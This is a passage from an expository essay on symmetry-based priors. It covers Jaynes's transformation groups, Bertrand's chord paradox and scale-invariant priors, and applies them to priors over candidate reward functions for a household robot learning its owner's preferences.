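Jaynes was not the first to use invariance here. He credits Henri Poincaré with finding the distribution of lines that stays the same under rotations and shifts of the plane, and *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) records that a writer named Schmidt required the same invariance in Bertrand's problem in 1926. Jaynes thought that Poincaré's argument had failed to persuade people because the problem doesn't state that random lines have this property. He added a reason for requiring it. If the question has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on details the question omits. Every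 step of the derivation therefore depends on the assumption that there is a definite answer, which Bertrand denied.

### What the straws showed

Jaynes and Charles Tyler tested the result by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle 5 inches across. They sorted the chords from 128 successful tosses into ten groups by length, and the counts fitted the predicted distribution closely. The sample is small but large enough to tell Bertrand's answers apart, because a result near 1/2 would be about four standard errors too high if the true probability were 1/3.

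Jaynes saw the experiment as an answer to von Mises, who had denied that such problems belong to probability theory. A distribution derived from what we don't know had correctly predicted frequencies, and Jaynes expected it to do so whenever the tosser lacks the skill to aim at a particular part of the circle. He did not claim that the derivation alone could guarantee this, since a precise machine could produce any distribution of chords on a given circle. He had proved that if the straws depart from the predicted distribution, they must give different distributions on different circles.

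Liu and Adams (2018), in *Experimental tests of Bertrand's question and the Duhem-Quine problem*, ran a larger version with 3,600 throws. They photographed each straw and added circles of various sizes and positions to the images, counting a throw only if the straw crossed the circle at two points. The probability of a long chord then depended on the length of the straw, because a straw of length $L$ can slide a distance of $L-\ell$ along its own line while still spanning a chord of length $\ell$, which makes short chords easier to span. According to their formula, which fits most of the data reasonably well, the probability is about 0.49 when the straw is ten times as long as the circle is wide, and 0.43 when it is twice as long. It reaches 1/2 only for infinitely long straws. Liu and Adams conclude that Jaynes replaced Bertrand's purely mathematical question with an experimental one, whose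 answer depends on assumptions about the straws and about which throws to count.

### A prior for an unknown scale

Jaynes developed the method to find priors, and the chord was a test case. Suppose the newspaper robot weighs its crate on an unfamiliar kitchen scale and doesn't know how large the scale's errors usually are. Let $\mu$ be the true weight and $\sigma$ the typical size of an error. The probability density of a reading $x$ is

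$$p(x\mid\mu,\sigma)=\frac1\sigma\,h\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $h$ describes the shape of the errors, such as a bell curve. Assume for now that the robot knows $\mu$. Which prior $f(\sigma)$ expresses complete ignorance of $\sigma$?

Jaynes defined complete ignorance by what would make no difference to us. If multiplying all the errors by a constant $a$ made the problem look different, we must have known something about their absolute size. So let $\sigma'=a\sigma$, and let $g$ be the density of $\sigma'$. Corresponding ranges have the same probability, which gives the transformation equation $f(\sigma)=a\,g(a\sigma)$. The symmetry equation is again $f=g$. Combining them gives

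$$f(\sigma)=a\,f(a\sigma)$$

Setting $\sigma=1$ turns this into $f(a)=f(1)/a$. The prior is therefore proportional to $1/\sigma$.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys had already proposed this prior for quantities known to be positive. Jaynes showed that being positive is not enough to justify it. Any real number $\mu$ can be written as $\alpha-1/\alpha$ for exactly one positive $\alpha$. If we are ignorant of where $\mu$ lies, a uniform density for $\mu$ is appropriate, and the density of $\alpha$ must then be proportional to $1+1/\alpha^2$ rather than $1/\alpha$, even though $\alpha$ is positive. The $1/\sigma$ rule applies to $\sigma$ because $\sigma$ is a scale parameter.

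Under this prior, the weight of a range depends only on the ratio of its ends, since

$$\int_s^{ks}\frac{d\sigma}{\sigma}=\ln k$$

Errors of 1 to 10 grams get the same weight as errors of 10 to 100 grams, or of 100 to 1,000. This series continues forever in both directions, so the total weight is infinite, and no constant factor will make it add up to 1. A weighting like this is called an improper prior, and it isn't a probability distribution.

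Jaynes suggested treating complete ignorance as an idealisation. No practical problem stays the same when its scale changes from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy, so real ignorance covers a limited range, and $1/\sigma$ applies within it. But the probabilities then depend on the limits. The probability that the errors are below 10 grams is 1/2 if they are between 1 and 100 grams, and 1/3 if they are between 1 and 1,000 grams. Ignorance of scale determines the shape of the prior, but the robot's designers must get the limits from something they know about kitchen scales. Jaynes also suggested using $1/\sigma$ as a reference for the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what else we know.

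Evidence can also turn an improper prior into a proper posterior. Jaynes's example is an experiment with an unknown probability of success $\theta$. He imagined a population with conflicting opinions about $\theta$ and gave everyone the same new piece of evidence, which multiplies each person's odds of success by the same constant. He reasoned that if the population is totally confused, the overall distribution of opinions should stay the same. That condition gives a prior proportional to $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$, which is the $1/\sigma$ rule applied to the odds. The posterior's total weight is infinite until we have seen at least one success and one failure, after which it is a proper distribution.

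Jaynes considered this prior's early behaviour an advantage. A chemist who sees one sample of an unknown compound dissolve in water expects every sample to dissolve, and the prior puts overwhelming weight near $\theta=1$ after a single success. Laplace's uniform prior gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving. We get Laplace's prior if we start from $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$ and observe one success and one failure, so Jaynes concluded that it suits someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible. Phrases such as "we know nothing about $\theta$" are too vague to decide between the two priors.

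### When an invariant weighting is unique

The general theory of weightings like these uses Haar measures, named after Alfréd Haar. A Haar measure gives a size to each set of transformations in a group, and a set keeps its size when we combine every transformation in it with one further transformation from the group. For a finite group, the measure gives every transformation equal weight. For rotations of a circle, the size of a set is its total angle. For shifts along a line, it is length, and for multiplications by a positive number $a$, it is the integral of $1/a$, as in the prior for $\sigma$. Every locally compact group has a Haar measure, and all the groups in this section are locally compact. The measure is unique up to a constant factor once we fix the side on which the further transformation acts.

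The total size of the group is finite exactly when the group is compact. Roughly speaking, rotations form a compact group because they eventually come back to where they started, while shifts and rescalings don't because they can go on forever. No probability distribution on a line can stay the same under every shift. Each interval of length 1 would need the same probability, and infinitely many such intervals fit on the line without overlapping, so the total would be zero or infinite instead of 1.

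The measure on the group gives a prior over the hypotheses most directly when they form a single orbit. If the group is also compact, there is exactly one invariant probability distribution on the hypotheses, as with the die and its 24 rotations. With several orbits, invariance leaves part of the prior undetermined. In an example from Jaynes, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both unknown. If we require invariance under rescaling the errors but not under shifting $\mu$, the prior has the form $k(\mu)/\sigma$, where $k$ can be any function.

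Straws on a plane form a single orbit, because a rigid motion can carry any line to any other. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, cites the standard result that only one measure on lines, up to a constant factor, is unchanged by all rigid motions. This measure gives equal weight to all directions and to all distances from a chosen point. The group isn't compact, and the measure of all the lines in the plane is infinite. But the lines that cross a circle of radius $R$ have finite measure $2\pi R$, and those that pass within $R/2$ of its centre have half that. Jaynes could therefore get a proper probability by considering only the straws that hit the circle. The robot could do the same for $\sigma$ only if it had some reason to restrict its range.

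Uniqueness also depends on choosing one group, and a verbal description of our ignorance may fit more than one. To derive his prior for $\mu$ and $\sigma$, Jaynes used the changes $\mu'=\mu+b$ and $\sigma'=a\sigma$, which move the true value and stretch the errors around it. They lead to a prior proportional to $1/\sigma$. But switching from grams to ounces multiplies the true weight as well as the errors, so we might prefer $\mu'=a\mu+b$ and $\sigma'=a\sigma$. These changes multiply areas in the plane of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by $a^2$ instead of $a$, so the same two steps lead to $1/\sigma^2$. Both sets of changes preserve the form of the distribution of readings, and we could say that both express ignorance of location and scale.

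### The same symmetries with other answers

Drory (2015) found the same kind of freedom in the chord problem, where it undermines the result. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* argues that rotation, scale and translation invariance can produce each of Bertrand's three answers, depending on how the chord is generated. The way of generating the chord determines what it means to move the circle and leave everything else alone.

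Suppose we attach each straw to a dart so that it can turn freely, and throw the darts at the floor. If a dart lands inside the circle, we turn its straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. Rotation and scale give the same formula as they did for Jaynes, with an unknown $q$. If we then move the circle, the dart stays at the midpoint and we turn the straw to make a new chord, whereas a tossed straw would stay in place and its chord would get a new midpoint. The density at the dart's position must therefore be the same whichever circle we measure from. Since the dart is at different distances from the two centres, $r^{q-2}$ must be constant, so $q=2$ and the answer is 1/4.

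Drory gets 1/3 with a spinning needle. An experimenter stands at the centre of the circle, spins the needle, walks in the direction it shows until reaching the circle, then spins it again and draws the chord along the new direction. Two angles describe the outcome, and rescaling the circle doesn't change them. Moving the circle imposes no condition either, because the procedure begins only once the circle is in place. But we don't know which way the experimenter was facing before either spin, so the density of the two angles must stay the same when we change the zero direction of each independently, and only a uniform density does. Jaynes had rejected the endpoint solution for violating scale invariance, but that conflict arose because he used concentric circles crossed by the same straw.

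| Procedure | What stays fixed when the circle moves | Probability of a long chord |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a long straw | The straw's line | 1/2 |
| Throw a dart that carries a straw | The chord's midpoint | 1/4 |
| Spin a needle at the centre, then on the circle | Nothing, since the spins come after the move | 1/3 |
| Balance a stick on the circle and let it fall | The point where the stick stood | 1/3 |

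The last procedure is Drory's reply to people who think straws are special because they select chords directly, rather than constructing them from points. A stick that stands on the circle and falls across it also lands as a chord. For one stick to make chords in two circles, both circles must pass through the point where it stood, so only movements that keep the circle passing through that point are relevant. These change the stick's angle by a constant, so invariance requires the angle to be uniformly distributed, which predicts that 1/3 of the chords will be long. In 700 trials, the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords (0.339) were long. That is very close to 1/3 and about six standard errors below 1/2. Jaynes's experiment and this one confirmed different predictions from symmetry.

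*A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) makes it even harder to settle the matter by requiring that actual chords be equally likely. It constructs finite sets of chords and picks one chord uniformly from each set. As the sets grow, the probability of a long chord still approaches 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how the sets are built.

Drory thinks Jaynes had the order of the argument backwards. Jaynes presented the experiment as a test of an abstract analysis, but the analysis was already a mathematical description of tossing straws. His rotation argument concerned two observers looking at one circle, while his translation argument compared two circles in different places, which required him to know what the straw would do.

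A defender of Jaynes could add the premise that the process producing the lines takes no account of the circle. Someone can toss a straw without knowing where the circle is, but Drory's other procedures depend on it. The dart's straw has to be turned towards a chord of a particular circle, the needle starts at its centre, and the stick starts on its edge. The premise seems to rule out these procedures, so that translation invariance means what Jaynes took it to mean. But it isn't part of Bertrand's question. He asked about a chord traced at random in a circle, and a person tracing a chord can usually see the circle.

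### A narrower question

Shackel had already made a similar objection on purely mathematical grounds. To compare two circles, Jaynes pairs a chord of one with the chord of the other that lies on the same line, and gives the paired sets equal probability. That makes sense for straws, but Bertrand asked about chords of any circle, and his question doesn't imply that choosing a chord in one circle also chooses a chord in another. Shackel argues that if the lines have finite length, Jaynes has answered a question about straws, and if they are infinite, he has answered a question about chords selected by infinite lines. Either way, the method of selection is more specific than Bertrand's.

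Shackel also notices a tension in how Jaynes describes the method. Jaynes warns against treating events as equally likely and recommends comparing problems instead, but his comparison ends by assigning equal probabilities to two regions. One could reply that these regions represent the same straws seen from two circles, so equating their probabilities needs no intuition about what is equally likely. But this defence depends on assuming that the straw's line is what both circles have in common, and Shackel disputes that. In a 2024 monograph, Shackel proposes a solution closer to Bertrand's own, in which a more general principle about knowledge limits where the principle of indifference applies.

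The best way to defend Jaynes is to give up the claim that the symmetries come from Bertrand's words alone, and to say that they belong to a stated problem that includes a procedure for producing the chord. Drory thinks the method is valuable in that role, despite the word "failure" in the paper's title. If the procedure is tossing long straws and we want the distribution of midpoints, the principle of indifference helps little because the toss doesn't select a midpoint directly, but we can derive the distribution straight from the symmetries of the toss.

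Sassoli de Bianchi develops this defence by splitting Bertrand's question into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to say what we are randomising. It might be a stick thrown onto a plane, two pebbles tossed independently onto the circle's edge, or one pebble tossed inside it. Each object has its own measure of size: the invariant measure on lines for the stick, the angles of two independent rotations for the pair of pebbles, and area for the single pebble. The hard problem is to say what "at random" means when we have chosen the object but don't know how it will be thrown.

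For the hard problem, Sassoli de Bianchi averages over all the ways of throwing the object. This strategy led Shackel to a regress, because there are infinitely many ways to weight the possible distributions. Sassoli de Bianchi replies that we don't have to choose among the weightings. Suppose we divide the range of distances into equal cells and require only that the weighting stay the same when we rearrange them. Any two cells then have the same average probability, because swapping them leaves the weighting unchanged. With $n$ cells, each gets $1/n$, however finely we divide the range. So every weighting that meets the condition gives the same average, the uniform distribution, and the answer for the stick is 1/2. Shackel's average of Bertrand's three answers, 13/36, applies to a different experiment, in which someone first chooses at random which kind of object to throw.

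The argument stops the regress only for someone who already knows which cells are equal. Sassoli de Bianchi proves that this knowledge can't come from averaging. Suppose we also allowed rearrangements that stretch some cells and squeeze others. Invariance under the ordinary rearrangements makes the distribution on a range from 0 to 2 uniform, so the lower half, from 0 to 1, has probability 1/2. Squeezing that half into the range from 0 to 1/2 would give the smaller range a probability of 1/2, but the uniform distribution gives it only 1/4, so no distribution is invariant under all these changes. Sassoli de Bianchi therefore accepts Shackel's point that different ways of describing the chords give different answers, and holds that the choice between them is part of the physical model of what we are throwing.

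### When the symmetries conflict

Jaynes admitted that having too many symmetries is as much of a problem as having too few. Translation invariance alone determines the chord distribution, but he still had to check that the result was scale invariant. The distribution for straws passes this test. If it had failed, he wrote, the problem would have had no solution, because its omissions would have imposed conditions that no distribution could satisfy. He called such a problem overdetermined.

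In Jaynes's version of the wine and water problem, a mixture is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three quarters wine. Jaynes suspected that the problem might leave so much unspecified that its group of transformations is too large, so that no prior is unchanged by all of them. Norton's proof about a number between 0 and 1 is a clear case of this.

Jaynes had no general test for telling in advance whether a problem has too few symmetries, too many, or just enough. He considered this a major weakness of statistical practice. He proposed presuming that a problem has a definite solution until someone proves otherwise, partly as a courtesy to the person who posed it. That is reasonable advice for a physicist who can check the answer by tossing straws. A designer choosing a prior over reward functions usually has no such experiment to run, so the designer has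 to decide which changes to a reward function leave the problem unchanged, and justify those choices by how the changes affect the owner's preferences and the evidence about them.

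## When are two candidate reward functions interchangeable?

Some pairs of reward functions deserve equal weight because of a symmetry. Suppose a robot has to leave a tea tray by one of three armchairs in a sitting room before its owner comes in and sits down. One armchair stands by the left wall, an identical one stands by the right wall, and a third stands halfway between them. The door is in the middle of one wall, and the left half of the room is an exact mirror image of the right half. The robot considers three candidates for what the owner wants: going left ($R_L$), going right ($R_R$) and staying in the middle ($R_M$).

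Let $g$ be the reflection that exchanges left and right. It moves every position to its mirror image and turns a step to the left into a step to the right. If we apply it to a reward function $R$, we get the function that rewards the mirror image of whatever $R$ rewards:

$$(gR)(s,a,s')=R(g^{-1}s,\;g^{-1}a,\;g^{-1}s')$$

Here $g^{-1}$ is the transformation that undoes $g$, which for a reflection is $g$ itself. The reflection swaps $R_L$ and $R_R$ and leaves $R_M$ unchanged.

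### What the reflection has to leave alone

Two candidate reward functions are interchangeable only if some transformation swaps them and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. The rest of the problem consists of the environment, the model of how the person chooses, the data, and whatever else we know about the person. This second condition is needed because we can swap any two candidates just by exchanging their names.

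For the environment, this means that mirrored actions must have mirrored results:

$$P(gs'\mid gs,ga)=P(s'\mid s,a)$$

A loose rug on the left side, where the owner sometimes stumbles, would violate this condition.

The model of how the person chooses has to treat mirrored behaviour alike. If $gD$ is the record $D$ with every position and step reflected, we need

$$P(gD\mid gR)=P(D\mid R)$$

Ramachandran and Amir used a model in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*}$. In that model, this condition follows almost entirely from the previous one. In a mirror-symmetric environment, every path has a mirror image that is just as likely when the person takes the mirrored actions, and the mirror image earns the same return under $gR$ as the original earns under $R$. So $Q^*(gs,ga,gR)=Q^*(s,a,R)$. For the action probabilities to match too, the only extra requirement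 is that $\alpha$, the person's reliability in picking good actions, has the same value on both sides of the room.

The data are unchanged if $gD=D$. Suppose the robot has watched the owner for ten evenings, and the owner sat on the left five times and on the right five times. Reflecting the record gives five of each again. The left and right choices come in a different order, but the order makes no difference if the model treats the evenings as independent given the reward function.

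Lastly, the prior must be invariant, so that $P(gR)=P(R)$. We are justified in using such a prior if the reflection leaves everything else we know about the owner unchanged.

When all these conditions hold, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(gR\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid gR)\,P(gR)}{P(D)}=\frac{P(gD\mid gR)\,P(gR)}{P(D)}=\frac{P(D\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}=P(R\mid D)$$

The second step replaces $D$ with $gD$, which is the same record. The third uses the condition on the choice model and the invariance of the prior. So $R_L$ and $R_R$ are still equally probable after the ten evenings.

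If the record is lopsided, the symmetry no longer makes the two candidates equally probable, but the other conditions still imply that $P(gR\mid gD)=P(R\mid D)$. For example, a robot that saw the owner sit on the left seven times and on the right three times will favour $R_L$ as strongly as it would have favoured $R_R$ if the counts had been reversed.

### One orbit or several

When a finite set of $n$ candidates forms a single orbit, like the faces of a fair die, the only invariant prior is the uniform one. Invariance makes all the probabilities equal, so each is $1/n$. Uniform weights are invariant because each transformation only rearranges the candidates.

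When there are several orbits, symmetry doesn't determine how to divide the weight between them, as with the die that might be heavier at the bottom. If orbit $i$ has $n_i$ members and total weight $w_i$, each member gets $w_i/n_i$. The $w_i$ can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

The sitting room has two orbits. $R_L$ and $R_R$ make up one, and $R_M$ is alone in the other. The invariant priors are therefore

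$$P(R_L)=a,\qquad P(R_R)=a,\qquad P(R_M)=1-2a$$

for any $a$ from 0 to 1/2. Giving each candidate a third is one of these priors, but the reflection provides no reason to choose it over the others. To derive thirds from symmetry, we would need a transformation that carried a side chair to the middle without disturbing the room, and there isn't one. Three identical chairs spaced evenly around a round table would be different, provided that nothing else in the room distinguished them. A third of a full turn would carry each chair to the next, so all three candidates would belong to one orbit.

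The choice of $a$ can determine where the tray goes. Suppose the tray scores 10 by the chair that the owner wants, 4 if it is one chair away, and 0 if it is two chairs away. Leaving it at either side has an expected score of $10a+4(1-2a)=4+2a$, and leaving it in the middle has an expected score of $8a+10(1-2a)=10-12a$. The middle is better when $a$ is below 3/7, and the sides are better when it is above. The robot therefore leaves the tray in the middle at $a=1/3$ and at one of the sides at $a=0.45$. Symmetry ensures that left and right have the same expected score, but the designer can't determine from symmetry alone whether they beat the middle.

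Further information sometimes determines the weights by eliminating an orbit. Swanson compares two urns in which every ball is either black or white. The first holds two balls, and exchanging the balls or the colours doesn't change our information. Two black balls must therefore be as probable as two white ones, and the two mixed combinations must have the same probability as each other. But the mixed combinations can have any total probability, so we can't conclude that each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. The second urn holds three balls, and we know that it contains at least one of each colour. The same kinds of exchange connect the six possible combinations into a single orbit, so each has probability 1/6. If we hadn't known that both colours were present, "all black" and "all white" would have formed a separate orbit with an undetermined weight. Similarly, if the robot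 learns that the owner never uses the middle chair, $R_L$ and $R_R$ get one half each.

### A right-handed owner

Now suppose the robot learns that the owner is right-handed. The room is still symmetric, and the record still contains five evenings on each side. But the reflection turns "the owner is right-handed" into "the owner is left-handed", which is false. Because the reflection now changes something we know about the owner, we no longer have our justification for an invariant prior.

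A fact can break the symmetry even if it might have no influence on where anyone sits. Swanson gives a parallel case. If we know only that a trial ends in either success or failure, exchanging the two words leaves our information the same, and each outcome has probability 1/2. If we also know that success is good, the exchange turns this into the claim that failure is good, which we don't know. The principle of indifference then permits any probability of success strictly between 0 and 1. Swanson recovers 1/2 by explicitly assuming that whether the trial succeeds is independent of whether success is good. A designer could likewise assume that handedness is independent of where people like to sit, but this is a claim about people, and research on related preferences gives some reason to doubt it.

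Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Where the 'bad' and the 'good' go*, tested 2,222 people in 12 countries. Participants read about a cartoon character who liked one animal and disliked another, and put the one the character liked in a box on the character's left or right. The right box was chosen by 61% of right-handers, and the left box by 58% of left-handers. The result for left-handers is less certain because there were only 154 of them. The pattern also varied by country, and in Iran 56% of right-handers chose the left box. According to *Specific to Whose Body?*, earlier experiments found a similar tendency in choices between products, job applicants and alien creatures, even when people answered aloud instead of using their hands.

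None of these experiments involved armchairs, and research on walking suggests that handedness could also have the opposite effect. *Neuropsychological Evidence Underlying Counterclockwise Bias in Running* cites one study in which right-handed people tended to turn left, and another that attributed people's choice of walking direction to both handedness and driving habits. So we can know that the two chairs are no longer symmetric without knowing which one should get more weight.

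Handedness may also affect how people choose rather than what they want, in which case the condition on the choice model fails. For example, an owner who prefers the right chair might take it on 80% of evenings, while an owner who prefers the left chair takes it on only 70%, because right-handed people drift to the right when they aren't paying attention. Five evenings on each side then have a likelihood of $0.8^5\times0.2^5$ under $R_R$ and $0.7^5\times0.3^5$ under $R_L$, which is about 3.9 times as large. If the robot started with equal weights on these two candidates and ruled out the middle, it should give $R_L$ a probability of about 80%, even though the record is balanced.

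We can recover a symmetry by reflecting the owner along with the room, so that $g$ also exchanges right-handed and left-handed people. If nothing else distinguishes left from right, an invariant prior satisfies

$$P(R_R\mid \text{right-handed})=P(R_L\mid \text{left-handed})$$

The results of Yamada and colleagues fit an equation of this kind fairly well: the gap between 61% and 58% is smaller than the left-handers' standard error of about 4 points. But the equation relates one kind of owner to another, so it doesn't make left and right equally probable for an owner whose handedness we know.

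The designer also cannot restore the equal weights by leaving the owner's handedness out of the robot's data. Most people are right-handed. In the study by Yamada and colleagues, 93% of participants were right-handed, and 59.5% of all participants put the good animal on the right. Someone who knows these figures does not have symmetric information about a person of unknown handedness. The handedness facts would cancel out only if left-handed and right-handed people were equally common.

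### No reason to prefer, or a reason to treat alike

Since the findings on handedness conflict, the designer might decide there is still no more reason to expect the owner to want the right chair than the left. Roger White, whose argument about squares concerned this kind of balance, calls it evidential symmetry. Novack reads the word "reason" as covering everything relevant to what we should believe.

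$R_L$ and $R_R$ are interchangeable if some transformation swaps them and preserves everything we know. Such a transformation turns every reason to believe one into an equally good reason to believe the other, so interchangeability implies evidential symmetry. The converse is false, because reasons of different kinds can happen to balance, as they might for the right-handed owner, without any transformation that turns one set into the other.

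Judgements of balance led to the contradictions about cubes and squares that Norton and Novack tried to escape. Swanson's rule is stricter because it requires an actual exchange of names. If we don't know the colour of a book, for example, no renaming turns "red" into "not red", so the rule doesn't determine the probability of red.

Exchanging names also has a weakness, however, because the result depends on which outcomes we name. The book and the trial have the same logical structure, since a book is either red or not red and a trial is either a success or a failure. The trial gets 1/2 only because both of its outcomes have names. If we had named only success and treated failure as its absence, the rule would have left the probability open, as it did for the book. A designer who enters two hypotheses into a program only as $R_1$ and $R_2$ has therefore created a symmetry by leaving out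 what they mean. If the hypotheses are then described, and the descriptions differ in any way that could affect which one is true, swapping the names no longer preserves the information, just as it doesn't once we add that success is good.

Probability theory has a standard term for one kind of symmetry between names. Quantities $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are exchangeable if reordering them never changes the probability of a pattern of values:

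$$P(X_1\in V_1,\dots,X_n\in V_n)=P(X_{\sigma(1)}\in V_1,\dots,X_{\sigma(n)}\in V_n)$$

for every reordering $\sigma$ and every choice of the sets $V_i$. Tosses of a bent coin are a good example. Heads followed by tails is as probable as tails followed by heads, even though heads may be much more probable than tails on each toss. Swanson proves that a probability model for a collection of such quantities satisfies his principle exactly when they are exchangeable.

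Exchangeability can justify equal weights for some hypotheses about people's wishes. Suppose that two housemates, Ann and Ben, share the newspapers, and the robot knows nothing that distinguishes them. There are four possibilities: both are saving the papers, neither is, only Ann is, or only Ben is. Swapping the names should not change the robot's probabilities, so "only Ann" and "only Ben" are equally probable. If the robot learns that exactly one of them is saving the papers, it should give each a probability of one half. The symmetry does not constrain the probabilities of "both" and "neither", because swapping the names does not swap saving with discarding. For the same reason, the robot has no comparable argument for giving saving and discarding equal weight in a house with one owner.

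*An empirical approach to symmetry and probability* argues that reasoning from physical symmetries, like those of a die, works well because of what we have learned from experience, and that symmetries we can recognise without experience need never constrain our probabilities, even our initial ones. On this view, we expect a fair coin to land heads half the time because of what we know about coins and tossing. The handedness experiments support the point that prediction depends on experience. A designer could not have discovered that about 60% of people would put the good animal on the right by studying the geometry of two identical boxes.

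Before seeing any such evidence, I think the designer should still give left and right equal weight. Suppose the designer knows the room only from a floor plan, which may have been printed as a mirror image. If they gave the left chair 70% on one version of the plan, they would have to give the left chair 70% on the other version too, but that would be the other real chair. Each real chair gets the same weight under both versions only if the weights are equal. I find this argument convincing as long as the designer's information is the same for both versions. It supports equal belief about where one owner will sit, not a prediction that half of all owners will sit on the left.

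*Probability and Symmetry* (2022) takes a position between these two. It argues that we can be justified in calling outcomes equally probable relative to a given class of symmetries, provided that the class has certain properties. It uses this idea to define relative probabilities, which can compare some outcomes with each other. In the sitting room, we could say that left and right are equally probable relative to the reflection without saying how either compares with the middle. We still have to defend the choice of symmetries, and the reflection of the room alone would be the wrong choice for the right-handed owner.

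### Which hypotheses about people's values qualify?

The hypotheses that meet the strict conditions mostly concern positions, labels or otherwise identical things, such as which of two identical mugs the owner regards as theirs, or which of two housemates wanted the window open. If the owner has left two identical locked suitcases in the hall, and the robot knows that one is for the airport and the other for the dump, exchanging the suitcases preserves all the robot's information. Each suitcase therefore has a probability of one half of being the one for the airport, though a mistake could still be very serious.

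The newspaper candidates fail the condition on the environment, even though the scores in their table are symmetric. Exchanging "put the crate out for recycling" with "start a second crate" turns $R_1$ into $R_2$, and the cellar scores 6 under both, but the table covers only one action. After a lorry collects the papers, nobody can get them back, whereas a second crate can still go out for recycling next week. The exchanged actions therefore don't have matching results.

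I expect that most competing hypotheses about what people value aren't interchangeable either. For example, we may not know whether someone cares more about honesty or about sparing people's feelings, or whether they care more about their career or their friends. To make the hypotheses in the second example interchangeable, we would need a transformation that turned careers into friendships and left the rest of human life unchanged, including how people acquire careers and friends, what they give up for each, and how often they regret neglecting them. At most, such hypotheses could have evidential symmetry, and even that is doubtful, since designers know a good deal about what people tend to want.

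Equal weights might still be right for other reasons. If a survey found that half of all households save old newspapers, a robot that knew nothing else relevant should give $R_1$ and $R_2$ a probability of one half each. The survey would then justify the weights, which should change if a better survey found that the share was 30%.

### A symmetric person or a symmetric prior

Another way to use symmetry in value learning is to assume that the person's reward function is itself symmetric. In the sitting room, this would mean that the owner doesn't care which side they sit on. An invariant prior doesn't require this assumption. It gives $R_L$ and $R_R$ equal weight, even though each strongly favors one side.

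*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which it is useful to assume a symmetric reward function. A robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid with a button in one square. The hand can move in four directions or press. Each episode lasts three actions, and the true reward function gives 1 point for each press that hits the button. A person evaluates the hand's behaviour while watching from below, where part of the scene is hidden. Because they can't tell exactly what happened, they give equal probability to all the episodes that fit what they saw and judge the behaviour by the average return of those episodes.

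The learner knows that only presses can earn a reward, but not which presses. The paper assumes that the person doesn't care how the scene is oriented. Under the eight symmetries of a square (four rotations and four reflections), the sixteen arrangements of hand and button fall into three types: the hand is on the button, next to it, or diagonally across from it. If arrangements of the same type must have the same reward, the learner has only three numbers to find, and the person's feedback determines them one at a time. One of the person's possible views is compatible only with presses from the diagonal square, so feedback on that view determines the reward for those presses. Another view adds only presses from a neighbouring square, and a third adds presses on the button.

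Without the assumption, feedback can't determine the reward function. The paper constructs a function $R'$ that gives 1 point for pressing in one arrangement where the hand is next to the button, and $-1$ for pressing in a mirror image of it. Whatever the person sees, they expect equally many presses in each arrangement, so the two contributions always cancel. Adding any multiple of $R'$ to the true reward function therefore leaves the feedback unchanged. A learner could match all the feedback and still believe that pressing the empty square next to the button is sometimes worthwhile.

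Assuming that the reward function is symmetric rules $R'$ out completely. A learner with an invariant prior could instead keep $R'$ as a possibility and give the same weight to its mirror image, which is $-R'$. These approaches are closer than they look, because the average reward function under an invariant prior is always symmetric:

$$g\,E[R]=E[gR]=E[R]$$

A learner that will get no further evidence acts on the average of the candidate reward functions, so a learner with an invariant prior behaves just like one that is certain of a particular symmetric reward function. The two behave differently when better evidence is available. If the person later watched the grid from above, their feedback could reveal that they did care about the difference between the two arrangements. A learner that had assumed a symmetric reward function could not learn this from the feedback, because it had given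 $R'$ a probability of zero.

In the tea tray example, a robot that was certain of the average of $R_L$ and $R_R$ would have no reason to ask the owner which chair to use, just as the robot with reward function $R_3$ had no reason to phone about the newspapers. It is plausible that nobody cares about the orientation of the scene with the button, but people often do care which chair they sit in. When they do, the designer should put the symmetry in the prior, so that the robot can still learn that the owner always sits on the left.

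## Can one prior respect every way of writing the same preferences?

$R_L$ and $R_R$ represent different preferences about where the owner sits. Many other pairs of reward functions look different on paper but represent the same preferences. If we double every score in the newspaper table, or add 3 to all of them, the robot should still act the same way. No useful probability distribution can stay exactly the same however we write the owner's preferences, although it seems reasonable to ask for a prior that does. The usual workaround is to write each set of preferences in one standard form, but the choice of form affects the weights.

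### Rewards that rank every policy alike

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable. The rankings agree exactly when we can turn one reward function into the other by some combination of potential shaping, redistribution over next states, and multiplication by a positive number.

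Potential shaping starts from a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives each state a number. It changes the reward for each step to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

with $\Phi=0$ at any state where the task ends. To see why this leaves the ranking alone, take a path of two steps, from $s_0$ through $s_1$ to $s_2$, with original rewards $r_0$ and $r_1$. The new return is

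$$\big[r_0+\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[r_1+\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of the middle state cancels. If the task ends at $s_2$, the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the path began. On a path that never ends, the last term after $T$ steps is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount.

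For example, suppose the robot carries the crate from the hall through the kitchen to the cellar, where the task ends. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and let the owner's reward function give 0 for the first step and 10 for the second, so the return is 9. With potentials of 2 for the hall and 5 for the kitchen, the shaped rewards are 2.5 and 5, and the return is 7. The shaped version only changes when the original reward is given, though someone reading it might think that the owner likes having the crate in the kitchen.

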